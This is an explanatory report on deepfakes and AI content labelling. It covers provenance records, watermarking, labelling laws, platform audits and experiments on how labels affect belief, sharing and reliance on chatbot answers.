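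A denial is also easier to believe when there is little evidence against it. If three witnesses filmed a speech from different places, someone would have to fake all three recordings consistently. Doubting a single clip from an unknown account may be reasonable, but liars benefit when people doubt the three matching recordings just as readily.

### Whether warnings make people doubt everything

In two experiments published in 2022, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned some Americans about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings didn't help people recognise manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to think that real ones were fake.

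It makes sense that a warning about one video would spread less doubt than a warning about video in general, and a student dissertation at the London School of Economics offers limited evidence for this. In *Deepfakes Exploring the effectiveness and unintended consequences of content warnings*, participants judged a set of videos, and one group saw warnings on four of the deepfakes. The warnings didn't make real videos seem fake or unmarked deepfakes seem more real, but they didn't improve accuracy either, which was about 60% overall.

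Good fakes can also make people more doubtful of real recordings, even without a warning. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 real voices in three experiments. Listeners called them human 81% of the time when they were mixed with invented AI voices, which were fairly easy to spot. The figure fell to 62% when other listeners heard the same recordings mixed with voice clones. In the third experiment, which mixed all three kinds, it was 72%. Listeners in every experiment knew that some voices were AI, so the difference came from the quality of the fakes.

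The harm from this kind of doubt depends on the mix of real and synthetic items. Suppose a warning leads the viewer whose feed is 10% synthetic to reject ten more clips in every hundred, without making them any better at telling real clips from synthetic ones. On average, they will reject one more fake and nine more real recordings.

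## Watermarks, origin records and labelling laws

People often can't tell from a clip whether AI made it, and whoever posts it may not want them to know. Technology companies have therefore tried to attach that information when the software creates the file. One method is an origin record, which is signed data attached to a file about how it was made and edited. Another is a watermark, a signal in the content itself that software can detect but people usually can't. A platform can check for either one and show viewers an AI label, a notice that AI made or altered the content.

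### One picture, from ChatGPT to the feed

For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a hyperrealistic picture of a person walking down a street. The file came with an origin record that follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes camera makers, news agencies, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Companies usually call these records Content Credentials when they show them to the public.

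To create the record, a generator first writes statements about the picture, such as which software made it and that AI generated it. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture. Finally, it signs the statements and the hash with a key that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public certificate.

Photoshop supports C2PA, so when someone crops the picture there, it can add a second signed record that describes the crop and includes the first record. An editor that doesn't support C2PA may remove the record or leave one that no longer matches the picture, and a checking tool will report the mismatch as an error.

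When someone uploads a file, the platform can read its origin record and show a label. It can also keep the record or discard it when it compresses the file. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their ChatGPT picture on Instagram, X and TikTok. After 24 hours, Instagram and X had labelled it. TikTok had not, although it says it reads C2PA data. When the researchers downloaded their test files again, most of the original records were gone. If someone saves and reposts such a picture, the next platform may therefore have no record to read.

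The AI Incident Database describes a test in which *The Washington Post* posted one video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. None of them kept the Content Credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was AI-generated.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the statements and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the statements are true. A camera can sign a genuine photograph of a burning car, and anyone can repost it with the wrong city and year in the caption. The camera would also sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

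The signing equipment can also fail. In 2025 a photographer found a flaw in Nikon's Z6III that let the camera sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. Platforms can also misread accurate records. In 2024 Meta labelled real photographs "Made with AI" when people had only retouched them, and after photographers complained it changed the label to "AI info".

A missing record proves even less, because most genuine photographs have never had one.

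### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is harder to lose by accident because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID uses two neural networks. One makes tiny changes to the pixels, and the other learns to recognise those changes even after someone has cropped or compressed the image. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files, Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect the signals they look for, although most others had disappeared.

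An origin record can list the software, the date and every edit, but a watermark usually shows little more than that a certain company's AI was involved. Reading a watermark also requires the right detector. Someone can ask Google's Gemini whether a picture contains SynthID, Google's watermark, but if Gemini finds nothing, the picture may still come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have removed the watermark. SynthID's coverage has grown as other companies have joined. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners. A person who wants to deceive others can still choose a generator that adds no watermark.

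### Watermarks in text

Text has no pixels, and it loses any attached record as soon as someone copies and pastes it. SynthID's text version therefore hides the signal in the choice of words. In a sentence about tomorrow's weather, for example, a language model could equally well choose "mild" or "pleasant". A simplified version of the method works like this:

1. The software draws two candidates for the next word, using the model's usual probabilities.
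2. A secret key, combined with the last few words, gives every possible word a score of 0 or 1, in effect at random.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software settles ties at random.

The scores change with the preceding words, so the software doesn't favour "mild" everywhere and readers don't notice the watermark. The real system runs a tournament with many candidates and many rounds of scoring.

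Anyone who has the key can later work out the score of each word in a text. In ordinary writing, about half the words score 1. In watermarked writing, more do. If the two candidates are different words, the chance that at least one of them scores 1 is 75%. If they are the same word, the chance is 50%. Suppose that they differ half the time:

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

So 62.5% of words should score 1, compared with 50% in ordinary text. The detector asks whether a text's total is too high to be luck. The table sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags no more than about 1% of ordinary texts:

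| Length of text | Average score, ordinary | Average score, watermarked | Flag at | Watermarked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 25 | 31 | 34 | About a quarter |
| 200 words | 100 | 125 | 117 | About 89% |
| 400 words | 200 | 250 | 224 | Over 99% |

These figures are for the simplified version and are not Google's error rates. When Google's researchers described their actual system in the journal Nature in 2024, they measured how many watermarked texts it caught while wrongly flagging 1% of unwatermarked ones. Watermarks were easier to detect in longer texts and harder to detect in predictable ones. When asked for the capital of France, a model has only one good word to choose, so the watermark can't influence the choice. Short factual answers, which are much of what people want from a chatbot, are therefore among the hardest to mark.

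Rewriting or translating a watermarked text replaces many of the words that carry the watermark, which weakens it. A detector with a false positive rate of only 1% would still wrongly flag about three of every 300 essays that students wrote themselves.

Some users worry that watermarks make AI writing worse by nudging the word choice. Google tested this on nearly 20 million Gemini replies and found almost no difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unmarked ones. The question came up again in August 2026, when Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text to comply with EU law. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade the writing.

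### The law in December 2026

Four large jurisdictions now have labelling rules, and they put the duty on different people:

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that supply generative AI | Mark output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
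| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Organisations and professionals who use AI | Visibly disclose deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 | The same |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post | Add visible and hidden labels, check for them, declare AI content | 1 September 2025 | Whatever other Chinese laws provide |
| California's AI Transparency Act | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Add hidden marks and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
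| California's AI Transparency Act | Large platforms | Show origin data to users and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 | The same |
| India's amended IT rules | AI tools and platforms | Label realistic synthetic media and embed lasting origin data | 20 February 2026 | Loss of legal protection for what users post |

The EU's rules for suppliers cover text as well as images, audio and video. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires marks to be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". It exempts tools that only help with standard editing. Suppliers must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

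Whoever uses the AI must add the visible label, and a hidden watermark isn't enough. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a deepfake as AI content that closely resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and that would falsely appear authentic. A flood in an invented village would therefore count, but a dragon generally wouldn't. AI-drafted text published on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it for more than spelling and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

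The AI Act's disclosure rules have a large exception for people who use AI privately. Someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media does not have to disclose that it is a deepfake. Anyone who regularly earns money from such posts must disclose it, and this may include accounts that X pays for the attention they attract.

Only Article 50's marking requirement was postponed. Suppliers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that this period has ended. National authorities enforce most of Article 50, but the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the EU's AI Office solely responsible for suppliers that build both the model and the product based on it. That should cover ChatGPT and Gemini.

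A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the code's approach for suppliers as multi-layered, including signed metadata and hidden watermarks. Using both makes sense because a watermark may survive when a platform discards the metadata. Companies that don't sign the code must prove their compliance another way and may face more questions from regulators.

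Google and Meta both signed the EU's code of practice on AI transparency in July. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents signing as a continuation of the labelling Meta began in 2024. But Meta warned against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people", and Google had a similar concern about added regulatory complexity, as PPC Land reports.

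Article 50 doesn't require social media platforms to label what their users post. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks, such as those to elections and public health. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to reduce them. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe marking deepfakes as a clear expectation under the act rather than a direct obligation.

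China's labelling rules cover AI services, platforms and users. AI services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, where the content could mislead, a visible one on the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers that the content is AI-generated if the metadata shows it, that it may be if only the user declared it, or that it is suspected to be if the platform finds other traces. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. Using different notices is more honest than using a single label for every case, but viewers have to notice the difference between "may be" and "suspected".

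California's act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed their name, the system and the date in each file where feasible, and must give users the option of a visible label. A 2025 amendment postponed these duties from January to August 2026 and added rules for platforms and device makers. From January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip origin data that meets a widely used standard, as far as is technically feasible. If they comply, the ChatGPT picture should still have its record when someone downloads it. From 2028, camera and phone makers must offer origin records on new devices.

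India relies on the threat of liability to make platforms label synthetic posts. Platforms with more than five million registered users must ask people whether a post is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the post if it is. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its usual protection from lawsuits over what its users post. That risk may make platforms quicker to remove posts as well as label them.

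### How often platforms label synthetic posts

The simplest audit is to post AI content and see whether a label appears. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, did this with 516 posts on five platforms, and only 169 (33%) were labelled correctly. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said, without agreeing to be quoted, that labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not reply.

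In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, with 67% each. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted 17 files from ten AI tools and found labels on 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Not every platform could accept all 17 files.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
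|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

Instagram has probably improved, but the table can't show by how much. The later test had only one or two files from each tool, and Indicator found that results depended on both the tool that made a file and the device used to upload it.

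Some failures happen because companies use different formats. Meta AI marks its pictures with a metadata field that the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, designed for this purpose. In Indicator's March test, Instagram recognised some of these pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they didn't read that field. By September, TikTok labelled a Meta AI picture but X did not. Gemini's files, which carried a C2PA record, SynthID and a visible mark, got a label everywhere.

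These tests are easy for the platforms, since nobody had tried to hide anything and 15 of the 17 files in September still had machine-readable signals. Posts from real users are harder to label. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in late August by searching four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and some AI-related terms. They examined 500 by hand, using the EU's definition of a deepfake. Among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

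The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they could see clear signs of it, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts that they had not judged synthetic had an AI label. The true labelling rate could be higher or lower than the one they measured, depending on whether the makers of the missed fakes left the signals in.

Viewers can therefore infer very little from the absence of a label. If 10 of every 100 clips in a feed are synthetic, and the platform labels a third of those and no real ones, about 97 clips have no label and 6.7 of them are synthetic. Seeing no label lowers the chance that a clip is synthetic only from 10% to about 7%.

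Platforms' own reports don't show how often they label AI-generated content. Platforms must explain their moderation decisions in an EU database, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counts about 153 million entries under "synthetic media" up to April 2026. Only about 1.42 million of these, or 0.9%, record a label. Platforms far more often reported removing a post or showing it to fewer people. But they don't log every label in the database, so the 0.9% doesn't measure how often they use labels. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos, according to the marketing site Make Influence, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many AI videos are on TikTok.

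### What platforms have changed

In May 2026, YouTube began using an internal system to detect realistic AI video and moved its AI label to a more visible place. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that creators who think the system is wrong can remove the label, unless they used YouTube's AI tools or the file's C2PA data shows that AI made all of it. People who film real events can therefore remove a false label, but dishonest creators can also remove a correct one. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of YouTube posts with a label rose sharply for uploads from the following months, and they think the new system may be the reason.

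On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it will stop recommending realistic AI posts that lack a label and will restrict accounts that keep posting them (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). The stricter rules cover images, which Instagram's disclosure requirement had left out in August. Creators can regain their reach by adding a label or winning an appeal. Instagram says a label won't by itself reduce a post's visibility, which gives honest creators a reason to disclose.

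The rule works only on AI content that Instagram detects, and the company admits that its systems can't identify all of it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. A genuine video would then reach fewer people until its maker wins an appeal, which could be too late for a witness to a breaking news event. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, questions whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much unlabelled AI content its platforms already carry.

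### Marking authentic content instead

All of these measures depend on someone marking fake media, and the people most likely to deceive have the least reason to do so. Some in the industry would therefore put more effort into marking real media. Net Influencer reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in December 2025 that "authenticity is fast becoming a scarce resource". He argued that fingerprinting real media would be more practical than fingerprinting fake media, with cameras signing pictures as people take them.

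The incentives are better for signing real material than for marking AI-generated material. A news agency wants people to know that its pictures are its own, so it has a reason to sign them and keep the record intact. A signed recording would also make it harder for a politician to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. During the French riots, for example, a newspaper could have published its footage with a record of which camera filmed it, when and where.

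Several professional cameras already sign their pictures, and Google's Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to every photograph taken with their camera app. But a signature is of little use to viewers if the platform strips it, which is also a problem for marks on AI-generated content. Indicator quotes Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps to lead C2PA, as saying that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

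Viewers who learn to expect a signature on real footage may dismiss a video from someone with a cheap or old phone. A protester may also have good reason to remove a record that gives the time and place of filming, even though C2PA doesn't require it to name the person. Until most cameras sign by default, a missing signature is a poor reason to call a recording fake, even though a signature can be a good reason to believe one is real.

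## What AI labels do to belief and sharing

A label can describe how content was made, as "AI-generated" does, or warn that it may mislead, as "false" does. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) calls these process-based and harm-based labels.

A single label can't do a good job of both showing that AI made something and warning that it is misleading, because some AI content is accurate and people also make false content without AI. A newspaper might illustrate an accurate article about a drought with an AI picture, while someone else posts a real photograph of an old flood as if it had happened yesterday. An "AI-generated" label would make readers wary of the accurate article and would not appear on the misleading photograph.

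Platforms can add process labels automatically when their software reads a file's origin record or watermark. A harm label can't be added until somebody has checked the claim, and on X even the few posts that get a Community Note usually wait hours for it. But viewers tend to treat a process label as a judgment of accuracy. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants said on average that each label, including the plain "AI-generated" one, helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true.

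Whether labels work also depends on what researchers measure. A person can notice a label and still believe the content. They can doubt an article's accuracy and still be persuaded by its argument, or stop believing a post and share it anyway.

### Noticing the label

In most experiments the label sits beside the only post on the screen, so people are much more likely to see it than they would be in a feed. Still, some of Wittenberg's participants wrote that they had missed the label at first glance. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

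People who notice a label don't always accept it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) truthfully warned some participants that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake. Afterwards, 60% to 82% of them agreed that it was, depending on the experiment. Most of those who agreed pointed to something in the video, such as a visual fault, and fewer than half mentioned the warning.

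### Believing the content

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 news headlines, half of them true, to nearly 2,000 Americans. ChatGPT had written half the headlines and people the rest. One group saw no labels, and another saw every AI headline correctly labelled. In two more groups, the researchers left some labels out or put some on human-written headlines. A fifth group saw "False" labels on the false headlines.

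The AI label lowered people's ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for the "False" label. The effect was similar for true and false headlines, so the label didn't help people tell them apart. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that carried it by mistake. Before any labelling, participants had rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones on a six-point scale. The label removed 0.21 points of that advantage.

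A second study, with 3,000 people in the US and the UK, helps to explain this. The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect when participants learned that it meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The label lowered ratings when participants learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and it lowered them about as much when they got no explanation. People who see an unexplained label seem to assume that AI did the whole job.

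Both studies recruited people who sign up for paid online research. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better. In mid-2024, participants read an article laid out like a BBC News page about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half the participants, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six rating the article a point lower.

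The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short introduction to generative AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that the introduction made AI writing seem more normal. If so, the drop may have shrunk since 2024, because many more people now use these tools.

Wittenberg and colleagues tested differently worded labels on posts with AI-generated pictures. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. An "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 and a "False" label by 0.23. In the second experiment, labelling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34.

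Every picture in those experiments was misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. The experiments could not show how people would respond to true posts with the same labels.

### Changing people's opinions

An AI label can reach nearly everyone who reads a message without making the message less persuasive. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, others were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

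Among those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and labelled messages raised it about as much as unlabelled ones (a difference of 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96). Given that margin, the label may have removed a small part of the effect, but probably less than a fifth. The label also had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

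The accuracy result conflicts with those of Altay and Gilardi and of Wang and colleagues. One likely reason is that this label described the AI as an expert. Another is that a reasoned argument gives readers more to judge, apart from its author, than a headline does.

The result for persuasion fits better with the British experiment, in which the label made readers less interested in universal basic income but didn't detectably change their support for it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes more mixed findings, including an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, so asking for their opinions before and after, as Gallegos and colleagues did, is a better measure.

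### Videos that people know are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky's participants had more reason to disregard what they saw, because a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt. In their second experiment, Americans watched a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently admit in a bar to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor and some saw a deepfake. A control group saw a version with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

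| What people saw | Average rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, after a general reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| Confession covered by noise | −0.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points over the control. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, more than a third as much. Of the 47 people who had seen either warning and said the video was fake, 45% still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. A third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, had similar results with a newer kind of deepfake.

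Carter doesn't exist, which weakens the evidence, because participants may have treated the video as part of a story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. But PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with real politicians, the American Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma. Deepfakes damaged their reputations even among viewers who realised that the videos were fake.

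The general reminder also reduced belief in Carter's guilt among people who watched the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49, although it didn't make them more likely to call that video a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. A warning about a specific video has to be accurate, because people who were wrongly told that the real confession was a deepfake tended to believe the warning.

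### Sharing

Labels that say only that content is AI-generated have little effect on what people say they would share. In Wittenberg's first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label lowered willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, while "Manipulated" and "False" both reduced it. The plain AI label again had no detectable effect in the second experiment. Altay and Gilardi found small drops in sharing in both their studies, but neither was statistically significant on its own.

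People share things for reasons other than accuracy, which may be why labels change what people believe but not what they share. Altay and Gilardi's control group rated true headlines as far more accurate than false ones, yet was slightly more willing to share the false ones. Someone who passes on a funny picture of a politician may not care that AI made it. A warning that the picture could mislead friends gives them a reason to stop, though a weak one. Even the stronger labels reduced sharing less clearly in Wittenberg's second experiment than in the first.

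The main results so far can be set side by side. A dash means that the researchers didn't measure the outcome.

| Effect of an "AI-generated" label | Belief or perceived accuracy | Opinion on the issue | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (Altay and Gilardi, first study) | Down 0.21 points out of 6 | – | No clear change |
| Misleading pictures (Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment) | Down 0.14 standard deviations | – | No clear change |
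| News article (Wang and colleagues) | Down 0.16 points out of 5 | No clear change | – |
| Policy arguments (Gallegos and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Three of these experiments measured what people said they would share, but none measured actual sharing. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which engagement declined for labelled content, so labels may have a larger effect in a real feed than the survey answers suggest.

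### True posts and unlabelled posts

To address a question that Wittenberg's experiment left open, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the EU and the US 24 social media posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated pictures or real photographs. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI picture, and a third saw the same labels, but some were misplaced. The table compares each labelled group with the group that saw no labels.

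| Post | Effect of having labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | People rejected it slightly more often |
| True claim, AI picture | People believed it less often |
| False claim, real photograph | People believed it more often |
| True claim, real photograph | No detectable change |

Only the top row shows a change that a platform would want, and it was small. People correctly rejected false claims 84.9% of the time when the AI picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where zero means guessing, this discernment averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, taking its presence as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true.

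The participants were told to look for false claims, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling. A person who spends two seconds on each post may rely on the shortcut even more, or may not notice the label.

The higher belief in unlabelled false posts is the most worrying result but also the least settled. Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with headlines and didn't find it in either study. People may treat photographs as proof in a way they don't treat headlines, which would make a photograph more convincing when it seems to have passed a check. Platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in real feeds. If the effect is real, the labels on other posts would have made the rest look a little more believable.

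In one recent experiment, putting an AI label on a post made it less credible if it was correct and more credible if it was false, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Lin and Zhang, writing in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2026, asked 433 people to rate posts about food safety and disease in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Sundar's machine heuristic could explain why false posts gained credibility, if readers assumed that a machine would be objective about a scientific claim. But Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike, so the boost for false posts needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

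### The penalty for disclosing

A label can also lower people's opinion of whoever used the AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI, because others saw their work as less legitimate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments, reports more than 3,000 participants and adds that trust fell even among those who already suspected AI use. *LLM or Human?* also describes another experiment, in which readers trusted the text as much as before but thought its creator was less qualified and had made less effort.

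This gives creators a reason not to disclose that they used AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) formally models this choice. In the model, viewers value a piece of content at $v$ if they don't know that AI made it, and at a fraction $f$ of that if they do. If the creator hides the use of AI and the platform detects it, viewers multiply the value by a further fraction $k$ to punish the concealment.

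Suppose that the platform catches hidden AI with probability $p$. A creator who discloses gets $fv$, and one who conceals gets $(1-p)v + pfkv$ on average. Disclosing therefore pays only if

$$f > \frac{1-p}{1-pk}$$

If the platform catches a third of hidden AI content and viewers punish the creator by halving its value ($k = 0.5$), creators do better to disclose only if labelled content keeps more than 80% of its value ($f > 0.8$). If the platform caught 90%, that threshold would fall to 18%. Better detection would thus encourage disclosure more than appealing to creators' consciences would. Instagram's plan to stop recommending unlabelled AI posts should help in the same way, at least for the posts it detects.

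Leaving out a disclosure can also make readers suspicious. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written the text. A disclosure ended that suspicion and made readers trust the abstract more. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. Disclosure may therefore help people who used AI lightly, especially where readers already expect everyone to be using it.

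### AI labels on news

Simon reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of nine countries, 24% of respondents said they had seen a label in the past week telling them that AI had made some news content, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a story. More people may have been shown a label without noticing or remembering it. EU law doesn't require a label on AI-drafted text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for, so many newsrooms can decide for themselves whether to add one.

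Readers say they want detailed disclosures of AI use, but these may make them trust an article less. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Some articles had no disclosure, some had one line, and some had a paragraph listing what AI had done and stating that human editors had reviewed the result. The single line didn't lower trust or the number of people willing to subscribe, but the paragraph lowered both. About two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted a short notice they could expand for more detail.

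Different wording may explain why this result differs from that of Altay and Gilardi, who found that explaining a limited role for AI removed the penalty. They told readers that a journalist had chosen the story and, in the mildest version, had also written it. The paragraph in the newer study listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking even when AI had done little, which may have made AI's role seem large. The newer study was also small, and everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so people may have grown more critical as they read.

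Participants could also spend a token to see the source behind an article. They did so more often when there was a disclosure, and most often when it was detailed. Prajod and colleagues treat this as a sign of lower trust, but it is sensible to check the source of an AI-drafted article. The newspaper would lose out, though, if the same reader then declined to subscribe.

Newsrooms may be able to limit the loss of trust from AI labels by listing the sources the AI used. Altay and Gilardi describe an American experiment by Toff and Simon in which readers found labelled articles less trustworthy, though no less accurate or fair. The loss of trust was much smaller when readers could see a list of sources. In a Swiss experiment, *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024), people became more willing to continue reading an article after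 learning that AI had written it or helped to write it. They were no more willing to read such news in future, so the effect was probably due to curiosity.

### Why label at all

Public demand is one reason for platforms to label AI content, even if labels barely change what people share and make some true posts less believable. Of the participants who saw labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% would like them on real platforms and 13.5% would not. A large majority of Altay and Gilardi's participants also favoured labelling AI content.

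People may want labels even if labels don't make anyone better at spotting falsehoods. Someone may want to read only what a person wrote, or to know whether a singer exists before buying a ticket. They need to know how the content was made to make that choice, even if the content is accurate. In Wittenberg's experiments, labels that mentioned AI worked best for informing people how content was made. The small effect on sharing is an advantage for a platform that only wants to inform people, because the label does little to limit the spread of harmless AI content.

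AI labels also seem to do little harm to the wider information environment. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Altay and Gilardi found that seeing the labels made people more worried about misinformation or less trusting of the news in general.

The argument that people have a right to know when content is AI-generated is weaker when they misread the label. Altay and Gilardi recommend that platforms label false AI content as false, instead of relying on "AI-generated" to imply it, and that they explain what the AI label means. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to tell users plainly that the label describes origin and not truth, but they leave to future research whether this would stop people from using the label as a shortcut.

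## How answer design affects reliance: citations, confidence and warnings

Chatbot users may need help deciding whether to accept an answer, though they don't need a label saying that AI wrote it. AI companies can help by adding links, reasons, expressions of doubt or a warning to the answer. Li and Aral found that links made AI answers seem more credible, but that helps only if the answer is right. A better test of a design is whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

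### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions and it gets 80 right:

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right (80) | 72 | 8 (under-reliance) |
| Chatbot is wrong (20) | 14 (over-reliance) | 6 |

This person accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 70%. Under-reliance means rejecting AI output when it is right, which they do for 8 of the 80 right answers, or 10%. Real people can show a similar imbalance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They accepted its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

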